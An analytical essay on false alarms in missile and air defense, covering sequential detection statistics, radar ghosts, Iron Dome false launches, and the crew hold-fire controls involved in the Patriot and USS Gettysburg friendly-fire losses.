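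*An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR for Ocean Ship Detection* (2025), a paper on finding ships from orbit, shows how to choose m by setting a limit on false alarms and taking the value that detects the most ships within that limit. Accepting a single detection in ten looks raises the chance of finding a ship from 37 percent to 99 percent, but makes false alarms about ten times as common. In the missile example with five looks, a false-alarm limit of 1 percent requires three detections. A limit of 0.1 percent requires four, which misses 8 percent of missiles. To stay under 0.1 percent and still catch 99.9 percent of missiles, the defense needs nine looks.

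### Wald's sequential test

A test with a fixed number of looks continues even if the answer becomes clear early. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed an alternative, the sequential probability ratio test. After each look, the computer calculates how many times more likely the results are if the object is real than if it is noise. It confirms the track if this ratio rises above an upper limit, drops the track if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another look.

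In the example, a detection is nine times as likely from a missile as from noise, and a miss is nine times as likely from noise as from a missile. Each detection multiplies the likelihood ratio of missile to noise by nine and each miss divides it by nine, so the computer only has to track the number of detections minus misses. If it confirms at +3 and drops at −3, the evidence at that point favors missile or noise by 9³, or 729, to 1. The test then gives the wrong answer once in 730 times.

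The next table compares Wald's test with two m-of-n rules, each of which stops as soon as its result is certain.

| Test | Wrong answers | Average looks | Most looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.86% | 3.3 | 5 |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 5.6 | 9 |
| Wald, limits at ±2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | No maximum |
| Wald, limits at ±3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | No maximum |

A test with a fixed number of looks needs nine to match the accuracy of the last row. Wald's test takes 58 percent fewer looks on average, but only a third fewer than a five-of-nine rule that stops early. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low can take fewer looks on average, whether or not the object is real. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the result.

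Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much time a sequential test saves over a fixed wait when noisy evidence arrives in a continuous stream, which approximates many small looks. If both kinds of error have the same limit, the sequential test saves between 36 and 75 percent of the time on average. The saving is 46 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 58 percent at 99 percent. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio makes both kinds of test take four times as long.

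These are averages, and a defense also has to survive the long waits. With limits at ±3, the test decides by the third look 73 percent of the time and by the seventh 98 percent of the time, but one track in 200 is still undecided after nine. At two seconds a look, nine looks span 16 seconds, longer than the whole spare time against the 900-meter-per-second missile. An engineer therefore has to set a cutoff and a rule for tracks still undecided when they reach it. If the cutoff is the fifth look and the software goes by whichever count is ahead, the decisions are identical to those of the three-of-five rule. The error rate returns to 0.86 percent because the extra accuracy came entirely from the few tracks that the test watched beyond the fifth look.

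The longest waits tend to involve objects that fit neither description. If the radar detects a faint missile on only half of its looks, the count stays near zero, and the test takes nine looks on average and drops the missile half the time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a similar example with coin tosses, in which a fixed test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one with a specified bias. Wald's test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it has that bias. The average rises to about 235 if the bias is smaller than specified and falls to 76 if it is larger.

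The two limits don't have to be the same distance from zero. Suppose missing a missile is worse than wasting an interceptor, so the defense confirms at +2 but still drops at −3. It confirms a real missile after 2.5 looks on average instead of 3.7 and still misses only about 0.14 percent of them, but it mistakes 1.2 percent of noise for missiles instead of 0.14 percent. Unequal limits can also reduce the advantage over a fixed wait. Doerks and colleagues found that when the permitted error rates are very small and unequal, the saving can shrink to almost nothing in whichever case, missile or noise, takes longer to decide.

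Trackers can use more information than whether each scan produced a detection. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) describes a filter that calculates the probability that a track represents a real target from the number of detections inside the search region and their positions relative to the predicted one. An echo at the missile's predicted position is stronger evidence of a real target than one at the edge of the region.

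### Errors that repeat at every look

All of these percentages assume that the error at one look is independent of the error at the next. The 2021 tracking paper assumes in its derivation that if a track does not represent a target, its detections are independent and spread evenly over the search region. This assumption describes random noise fairly well.

A few persistent errors are enough to change the result. Suppose that 1 percent of false tracks come from a source that the radar detects as reliably as a missile, 90 percent of the time, and that the rest are noise. The three-of-five rule then confirms 1.8 percent of false tracks instead of 0.86 percent. Wald's test with limits at ±3 confirms 1.1 percent, and almost nine in ten of those come from the persistent source. More looks cannot bring the figure much below 1 percent, because each new look at a persistent error supports the wrong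 answer.

Interference from a transmitter that stays on can have this effect, as can a hillside or a large bird that returns a strong echo on every pass. The software may be able to deal with these without waiting. radartutorial.eu describes a clutter map, which records places that return strong unwanted echoes so that the tracker doesn't start new tracks there. However, a missile crossing such a place gets its track later.

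Radar ghosts, which are false targets produced when a signal takes an unexpected route, are harder to rule out because they move. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) describes the geometry for one reflecting surface. If the signal travels directly in one direction and bounces off the surface in the other, its path is longer than the direct round trip used to calculate range. Depending on the route, the ghost appears in the direction of the real object or its mirror image. Because the ghost's motion depends on the real object's, it follows a smooth path and keeps appearing about where the tracker predicts.

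Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, recorded and labeled such reflections for car radar and called them a major potential source of false detections. Streets have many surfaces that are effectively flat at radar wavelengths. An air defense radar pointed at the open sky encounters fewer of them, so we can infer little from these results about how often it produces ghost detections.

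Two similar radars operating in the same mode can also create a false target, or ghost, when they track the same aircraft. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests that this could explain the false missiles that Patriot radars reported in Iraq in 2003. A pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo. The first radar processes it as an echo from farther away. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 30 kilometers of round-trip travel, so the ghost appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. Because it is farther out along the same line of sight, it also appears higher, and it appears faster because the same change in angle covers more distance. Postol shows that for certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of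 descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

The mechanism is physically sound, but nobody has shown that it caused those false missiles. Postol estimated the batteries' positions and calls the explanation a guess. If the guess is right, the tracker could have kept adding detections to the ghost for as long as both radars tracked the aircraft.

More sensor evidence helps least when a real object fits the threat profile, because the radar is already measuring it correctly. On July 28, 2026, an Israeli interceptor was launched at artillery fire that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had aimed at Lebanon, according to Israel National News' *Interceptor mistakenly launched in response to IDF artillery fire* (2026). A similar launch occurred near Gaza on September 5. The army first reported a false target and then, according to Israel National News, identified it as IDF fire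 from operations in the southern Gaza Strip. NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site, named the defense system as Iron Dome. More radar observations would have confirmed only that the object was a shell in flight, but a message from the gunners could have shown whose it was.

### What more time can still correct

Waiting helps against a repeating error if the object starts to behave differently. An aircraft that the software has labeled a missile may turn away or slow down. A ghost disappears when the aircraft causing it leaves the area that both radars cover. The time this takes is unpredictable. Postol's chart shows a ghost on a missile-like path for about 25 seconds, longer than the 9 to 15 seconds American destroyer captains had against Houthi ballistic missiles.

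Otherwise the correction has to come from a different sensor, which also takes time. Suppose a second ship's radar detects the 900-meter-per-second missile 5 kilometers later than the first ship's radar does, a delay of 5.6 seconds. The second radar looks every two seconds, so it needs another 4 seconds to get three detections. If the data link sends an update every 4 seconds, the report may be delayed by up to 4 more. It then arrives up to 13.6 seconds after the first ship's detection. With a reaction time of 10 seconds, the first ship loses as much as 3.6 of its 12 spare seconds by waiting for the report.

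Waiting for the second radar takes more of the spare time if that radar starts looking only after the first ship has declared a threat. Three detections and the wait for the link then use up to 8 seconds of that time. Against a mortar shell, where the margin is about 8 seconds, the same request would use the whole margin.

### Iron Dome and the machine guns, March 25, 2018

Iron Dome is Israel's defense against short-range rockets, in service since 2011. Its radar tracks a projectile, its computer predicts where the projectile will land, and the system normally fires only if that is in a populated area. On the night of March 25, 2018, during a large Hamas exercise in the Gaza Strip, it fired several interceptors at what turned out to be machine-gun fire.

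Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, told reporters the next day that the system had identified a launch toward the community of Zikim. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, quotes him as saying, "There was system over-sensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide." Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, gives the same quote, but Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, attributes a remark about a five-second reaction time to another senior air defense officer.

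The five seconds are consistent with the range, which Zitun's account puts at five kilometers. A rocket fired that far at 45 degrees is in the air for about 32 seconds, and one on a flatter path for less. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight must also fit into that time.

It is less clear whether a longer wait would have exposed the mistake. Something was flying, and it followed a ballistic path, as unpowered projectiles do. Haimovich told reporters that he hadn't cared at the time whether it was a mortar, a rocket or a heavy machine gun. Random noise would probably not have produced a steady track over five seconds of repeated radar looks, but bullets could have. Air slows a bullet faster than it slows a heavy rocket, so a longer track might have separated the two if the radar was following single bullets and not blending many together.

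TWZ's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* suggests that a dense string of bullets may have triggered the radar, which can track objects as small as mortar shells. The article also describes the official explanation as a little odd and says the army may have withheld another cause. Davidovich (2018), in *Iron Doh! 10 things to know for March 26*, adds that press photographs showed rocket trails during the exercise, although none of the rockets flew toward Israel. According to Davidovich, gunfire had set off rocket alarms before but had rarely led to an interceptor launch.

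Sources disagree on how many interceptors Iron Dome fired. Ahronheim, Guttman and Davidovich all give 10. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives about 20, although the same newspaper published Davidovich's figure. TWZ gives 11 in its headline, but it counts salvos of five, three and four in videos, which total 12. Ten has the most support, though the three articles that give it may all rely on the army's count. Most of these sources price an interceptor at $50,000, but Guttman prices it at $100,000.

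The army had raised the system's sensitivity on purpose. According to Ahronheim, it did so after assessing the demonstrations planned along the Gaza border for the following weeks. Haimovich insisted that there was no human or technical error, and he defended the battery commander's decision to intercept. Gross reports him saying that the air force tries to balance sensitivity against false alarms and that "the tension is constant."

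The army did not explain which setting it had changed. It may have been the minimum echo strength that counts as a detection. In the earlier example, suppose that accepting weaker echoes raises the chance of a detection per look from 90 to 95 percent for a real rocket and from 10 to 20 percent for noise. The three-of-five rule then confirms 99.9 percent of rockets instead of 99.1, but it also confirms 5.8 percent of noise instead of 0.86, almost seven times as much. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often real rockets come and on the consequences of a false launch.

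In Zitun's article, Haimovich also says that he will intercept threats in quiet times that he would let pass in an emergency. On a quiet night, a false launch mostly costs money and frightens people, but in a long war it also uses up an interceptor that the battery may need an hour later. In this incident, the launches set off sirens across the region, and Davidovich cites a report that six people needed treatment for stress. An Israeli tank also fired at two Hamas positions after the alarm.

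### Other false launches

A similar Iron Dome error had occurred earlier, on November 17, 2015, when gunfire inside Gaza set off a siren and a battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed the launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive. The evidence that there was no target came only after launch, and the interceptor then exploded in midair.

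Later in 2018, Iron Dome fired again with no rocket in the air. The army attributed this launch to "an incorrect identification", according to The Jerusalem Post, and did not mention sensitivity. In February 2023, the army announced that it had intercepted a drone over Gaza, then withdrew the claim. *IDF defends use of Iron Dome* (Fabian, 2023) reports that the army's investigation could not establish whether there had been any aerial target but found that the launch had followed protocol. The next evening, heavy machine-gun fire set off rocket sirens in Sderot and nearby towns, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms 'unnecessarily' sound in Sderot, border towns*.

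The two launches at Israel's own shells in 2026 were among at least six mistaken launches in under three months. Israel National News reported another launch at friendly fire, in southern Lebanon, on August 5. Its *Interceptor launched at false target near Lebanese border* (2026) describes a launch near the border community of Zar'it on August 18. Interceptors were also launched at false targets over southern Lebanon on September 25 and October 16. These reports are news briefs of a few sentences, and most don't name the defense system or say what the radar had detected.

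The launches of November 2015 and March 2018 are the best evidence of a trade-off, because explanations of both link the mistake to higher sensitivity. The other cases show only that false launches recur. None of the accounts include how many false tracks the systems rejected, or how many real rockets a less sensitive setting would have missed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the army chose the right setting.

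## Stopping points that a crew can set

After the software declares a threat, the crew's chance of stopping a mistaken shot depends largely on how they set up the weapon beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that Phalanx, Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis system can all select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Crews have controls that interrupt an engagement, and these differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

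| Control | What it interrupts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to fire | An engagement that the system has prepared | No shot |
| Veto | An engagement under way in automatic mode | The weapon fires |
| Launchers on standby | The launch, while the rest of the system keeps working | No shot |
| Fire-inhibit switch | The electrical path to the weapon | No shot |
| Approval from a higher headquarters | The battery's authority to fire | No shot |
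| Abort in flight | The interception | The interceptor flies on |

The control prevents a shot only while it is set. Someone eventually has to take the launchers off standby or switch the firing circuit back on, and in 2003 a Patriot battery fired at that moment.

### Phalanx and Aegis

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a Navy training manual, describes an automatic and a manual mode for Phalanx. In automatic mode, the system searches, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. To stop the engagement, an operator must use a manual override. The mode the Navy calls manual is actually semi-automatic. The system does everything up to the shot, displays a "recommend fire" signal, and waits for the operator to fire the gun.

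Manual mode is practical against slow missiles but close to useless against fast ones. Suppose the signal appears when the missile is 5 kilometers away, at the outer limit of the gun's range, and the operator takes 5 seconds to respond. A missile flying at 306 meters per second gets about 1.5 kilometers closer in that time, which still leaves the gun some time to fire. One flying at 900 meters per second covers 4.5 kilometers, which puts it half a kilometer from the ship, where the gun has little effect.

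In automatic mode, the gun fires as soon as it is ready, so the hold-fire window is close to zero and an operator using the override may only manage to cut a burst short. The override works in time mainly when someone has already recognized the aircraft from other information.

On ships without Aegis, the Ship Self-Defense System offers a similar choice. It can display "recommend engage" and leave the decision to the operator, or it can respond automatically by firing weapons, jamming, or launching decoys. According to the same manual, the time from first detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it is less than a minute.

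On an Aegis ship, the crew can give consent much earlier. *Fire Control Systems*, from a Navy training manual, describes "doctrine statements", rules operators enter to define automatic actions for any target that meets certain conditions. For example, a statement might make the ship fire at any track that is within 20 kilometers, approaches at more than 250 meters per second, and doesn't answer the IFF challenge. A cruise missile at 300 meters per second meets those conditions, but so does a returning fighter at 260 with a broken transponder.

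With such a statement in force, the crew has approved firing at a class of objects, perhaps hours before one appears. Unless someone intervenes, the ship fires at any object that fits. The crew can raise the minimum speed to 280 meters per second to exclude the fighter, but then the ship also won't fire at a missile flying at 270 until a person approves.

Operators can instead handle engagements themselves. They then select the weapon, but the system still calculates the timing and the intercept point, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships.

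### Switches in the firing circuit

A physical switch can stop a launch even when the software is wrong. In 1986 the Navy commissioned its first cruiser with a vertical launching system, which holds each missile in its own canister inside the hull. The crew no longer moves a missile onto a rail before firing, which removes a visible warning of launch. Each missile is connected to the firing circuits as soon as it is loaded.

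*VLS* (Schneider, 1987) describes a key-operated "launch enable" switch for the Navy's shipboard missile launcher. Schneider was technical director of the Navy office responsible for the launcher on surface ships. The switch keeps all the missiles electrically isolated until the captain or the tactical action officer, who can direct the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, authorizes firing. It is normally in the combat information center. Turning the key closes one set of relays on the path to each missile, but other relays farther along stay open until the launch sequence sends its own signals.

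Turning the key back stops all launches across the system, including any in progress, and the computers can then make the missiles safe. But a captain who does this to save a friendly jet also stops the shot at an incoming missile behind it. Patriot's engage hold order blocks automatic fire at only one target and leaves the rest of the defense working.

The launcher also holds fire by default when its communications fail. If it loses contact with the computer directing a missile type, and the backup link also fails, it automatically shuts down the missiles it was preparing for that computer.

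Some barriers take far longer to remove. Training slides for Navy officers, which cite a 1994 tactical note and are posted on the Federation of American Scientists website, describe three "weapon postures". Under the most restrictive, *Weapon Posture 3*, the crew removes the firing devices and the captain keeps them. Returning to a less restrictive posture may take several hours. The least restrictive, *Weapon Posture 1*, leaves the devices installed and lets the commander allow automatic tracking and engagement. Even then, an operator must take further action before any weapon can fire.

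Several hours is too long when a sea-skimming missile leaves 62 seconds to respond, so a captain has to choose the posture in advance, based on the expected danger. FAS's *Weapon Postures & ROE* acknowledges that the postures reduce the risk of inadvertent firing but may impede the ship's own defense. Navy practice may have changed since the 1990s.

### Patriot in 1991

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use its automatic mode, according to Hawley. The Army began upgrading the system in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Early in the air campaign, soldiers in Patriot units had no part in the decision to fire.

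That last detail comes from the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a chapter of a postwar review of Iraqi missile attacks. Patriots reacted to false targets from January 18, but Iraq did not attack the Kuwait theater with ballistic missiles until the evening of January 20, when it targeted the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia. An Army battery at Dhahran nevertheless received credit for intercepting a Scud on January 18. Most reports did not identify that day's incidents as false targets until after the war.

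The reviewers counted 20 false target detections. Patriot batteries fired at only some of them, launching 22 missiles according to one report and 24 according to an official. The reviewers found no evidence that Patriots engaged any false targets after January 23, although the war lasted another five weeks.

During the war, Patriot units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Technicians also corrected the software, and units fitted makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars, which had been open to stray signals from friendly jammers, airport radars and other equipment. These other changes make it unclear how much the manual mode helped to end the false engagements. The reviewers presumed that the equipment and software fixes had ended them.

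To separate the effect of requiring operator consent from that of the technical fixes, one would need to know how many false missiles still appeared on the screens after the switch to manual. If they kept appearing and operators declined to fire, the consent requirement prevented launches, but if the screens were clear, the technical fixes did. The review does not give that number or the date when units changed modes.

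The Army did not keep manual mode as the normal way of engaging ballistic missiles. Hawley urged caution about automatic mode in 1992, but Patriot batteries were still using it when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

### The F/A-18 loss of April 2, 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and classifying objects, but none of its launchers were ready to fire. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged.

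The events of April 2 are known from three main accounts. One is the U.S. Central Command's summary of its investigation, which the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes. Hawley, who took part in the Army Research Laboratory's study of the losses, gives another. The third is by Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television report that relies on unnamed sources for the shootdown itself. Together they give this sequence:

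1. Shortly after midnight, two Navy F/A-18s were over central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the command center, which also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front reported a missile too. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for their own position.
3. The matching reports made everyone involved more confident that the missile was real.
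4. The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system had everything it needed, and it fired two interceptors.
6. The crew could have opened a display that showed whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors left before anyone could check it.
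7. The F/A-18 was hit, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

By Hawley's account, the tactical director meant only to prepare the launchers. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The Washington Post article instead describes the command center as ordering the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary is closer to Hawley's version. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors were then launched. According to the summary, the battery obtained launch status in a way that violated procedures. Riggs's sources also say that the launchers were ordered up and that an automatic launch followed. The evidence favors an order to get ready over an order to fire, though only Hawley describes what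 the director intended.

Accounts also differ on what the radars were tracking. Central Command and Riggs say the radars misidentified the F/A-18 itself as a missile. Hawley said the same in a 2011 article, but in 2017 he described a false track caused by interference, with the jet merely nearby. The difference affects how much the second look could have achieved. The jet's speed would probably have exposed the mistake if the radar was following it, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed on the display. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question is hard to settle.

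According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 suddenly appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles farther south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther from the apparent threat, took time to examine the flight data, and did not fire.

The same sources say that the next day 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of Echo Battery, the unit that had shot down White. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers distrusted the tracks and held fire. If these accounts are right, neither battery could have been set to fire automatically at those moments, because it would then have fired unless its crew stopped it.

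### How to end a hold

Standby blocked only the last step of an automatic engagement. While the launchers were on standby, the software could still accept a false missile as a valid target, and making a launcher ready then removed the only remaining obstacle to firing. The tactical director meant that action as preparation, but it caused the system to fire.

Ending a hold should not fire the weapon. After the launchers become ready, the system should wait for someone to consent to the engagement, or at least for a separate command to resume automatic fire. It should also list the tracks it would engage immediately. A crew that sees one ballistic missile on that list can still check its speed, ask the air controllers about friendly aircraft, or keep the hold.

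The Army later made a change along these lines. Some Patriot units had adopted standby as their usual way to prevent automatic engagements, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), in which Hawley describes the laboratory's work after the war. He considered standby a poor solution. The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which also prevents automatic fire but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The launchers can presumably stay ready in the meantime, so the crew can spend the whole hold-fire window checking and still fire promptly.

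Weapon Safe has the usual weakness of consent, which is that a distracted operator can let a real missile through. It also becomes harder to use as the number of missiles grows. A FROG-7 ballistic missile leaves at most about 65 seconds to spare. If several arrive together, an operator who needs 5 seconds to approve each engagement can approve 13 in that time, but only by starting at once and making no further checks. Hawley accepts that a large ballistic missile attack may require a high level of automation because it could overwhelm people trying to control each shot. A crew needs a way to return to automatic mode for such an attack, but returning should be a deliberate choice and not a side effect of readying a launcher.

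Separate barriers help only if one action can't remove them all. Schneider describes a rule that every firing function on the ship's launcher needs at least three interlocks, including manual and automatic ones. The key is one of them. But if the ship is in automatic mode and the software has already accepted a false target, the automatic interlocks may clear without another human decision. Turning the key could then have the same effect as readying the Patriot launchers did, unless the system requires a new approval to fire.

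U.S. policy supports the same view but doesn't settle this detail. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits to end it or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute. A ready command that can also fire the weapon is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

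### Approval from a higher headquarters

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This was stricter than ordinary weapons hold status, which allows self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

If headquarters doesn't answer, the battery doesn't fire. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, and he thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, but his objection went untested because there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, which Hawley considers lucky.

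Whether a battery has time to ask depends on the missile and the communications. Suppose a battery needs 5 seconds to report a track, the controller takes 15 seconds to decide, and the answer takes 5 seconds to come back. Those 25 seconds fit within the spare time for a FROG-7, but destroyer captains had only 9 to 15 seconds against Houthi ballistic missiles. If three batteries report different missiles at once and one controller handles them in turn, the last battery waits 55 seconds, which uses most of the spare time even for a FROG-7. If the link fails, as Echo Battery's did on April 3, the battery can't fire.

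One compromise is to require approval for shots at aircraft and cruise missiles and to authorize shots at ballistic missiles in advance. Aircraft and cruise missiles often leave more time. In the earlier example, a cruise missile approaching an airfield over flat ground left about 160 seconds to spare. A serious weakness of this compromise is that the system's own label would determine which rule applied. On April 2 the system labeled White's jet a ballistic missile, so the advance authorization would have covered the shot.

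Approval is most useful when headquarters has evidence that the battery lacks. The Patriot command center, a level above the batteries, accepted the same mistaken track, so it added confidence without an independent check. An Air Force controller who knows which aircraft are in the area, and where they should be, is better placed to catch the mistake. Requiring approval also forces the battery to ask before it fires, whereas a controller who can only intervene may not hear about the track in time.

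### Abort in flight

A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight still has time to stop the engagement after firing. The interceptor continues toward the target unless someone acts, so an abort works like a veto in automatic mode.

The interceptor's flight time limits how long a crew has to call off a shot after launch. In the sea-skimming example, the interceptor takes only 3.3 seconds to reach a missile 2 kilometers away and nearly 22 seconds to reach one 13 kilometers away. If a check takes 10 seconds and the abort command another 2, the crew can stop only the longer shot.

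A crew can add this time to the spare time by checking until the latest useful launch, then firing and continuing to check. Adding the interceptor's flight time, r/u, to the earlier formula for spare time cancels the r/u there, so the longest time available for checking is

(D − r)/v − t − a,

where a is the time an abort command needs to take effect. The interceptor's speed no longer matters. A slower interceptor has to leave earlier, but the crew gets those seconds back during its flight. For the sea-skimming missile at 900 meters per second, with a 10-second reaction time and 1 second for the abort, the total is about 14 seconds. Waiting until the last moment also gives up any chance of a second shot, and a crew that has just fired may find it harder to doubt the target.

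The Army board found that the evidence on April 2 was enough to justify an abort, but Hawley thought the tactical director did not deserve the reprimand it recommended. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, encouraged by their commanders' attitudes and a widespread belief in the system's reliability. He also doubted they ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

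The board may have been right about the evidence but wrong about the time available. To abort, someone had to notice that the track was doubtful, interpret the data and give the order while the interceptors were in the air. Three sets of operators had just agreed that the missile was real, and one crew believed it was aimed at them. The director may not have expected a launch. In those circumstances, requiring consent before firing would have been a much stronger safeguard than the power to abort.

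Stop orders did not save a friendly aircraft in a more recent case either. On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew had misidentified the jets as Houthi anti-ship missiles, and the captain had decided to shoot, so requiring consent did not prevent the mistake.

According to the Navy investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the words "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, and the battle watch captain gave no order to negate the engagement, break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and most of those five minutes came afterward. According to the article, commanders recognized the danger too late to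 prevent the loss. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that there were calls to cease fire, but people ignored them or didn't hear them.

The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and then turn toward them. They ejected before it hit. The crew of the other F/A-18 saw the explosion and then saw another missile leave the cruiser. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor had burned out. Only an almost immediate cease-fire order after the first launch could have prevented that launch.

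## What people do with the time they have

A control that can stop a shot helps only if someone uses it on the right track before the weapon fires. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait on March 22, 2003, had about a minute to do that, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry. The inquiry board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

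### The Tornado's minute

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base, and it followed the published speeds and heights. As it began to descend, its path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

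The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The summary doesn't include how much of the minute the crew used or how long the reclassification would have taken, so the necessary delay might have been longer than a minute. The crew also couldn't have known that waiting would help. As far as they could tell, it meant letting a missile get closer to their own radar.

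Training also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's particular weapons or to recognizing a false alarm.

The crew also couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

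Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had no Mode 1 codes loaded, perhaps because of the same communications problems. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, but having them would have saved the aircraft only if the fault in its IFF affected Mode 4 alone. The board thought the aircraft's IFF had most likely lost power, which would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

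There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF challenge during its mission. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and a British air defense unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. The crew didn't know they were flying without IFF, possibly because some power failures didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff. A check at that point doesn't use any of the hold-fire window, and a pilot whose aircraft fails it can follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

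McCarthy (2013) reanalyzed the loss in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. In Leveson's model, accidents happen most often when a controller's picture of a process doesn't match the process. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them. Waiting would have helped only if something had changed that belief in the meantime, and the most likely change was a new label from the same software that had made the mistake.

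### USS *Gettysburg*

The two F/A-18s that USS *Gettysburg* fired on in December 2024 were also friendly aircraft returning to base. This time the captain decided to shoot, so there was no automatic engagement to veto.

The Navy's investigation, released a year later, attributes the misidentification to too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up insistently when they think something is wrong.

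*Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defense. According to The War Zone, it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strike on the Houthis. The Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles earlier than the crew expected. The cruiser then had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

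Other sources of evidence were failing too. Link 16, the network the ships and jets use to share tracks, went down for about three hours that evening, Marine Corps Times reports. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but its performance had been poor for weeks. The cruiser's IFF had intermittent faults, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Observers aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The system labeled the two jets "unknown", and the crew then took them for anti-ship missiles.

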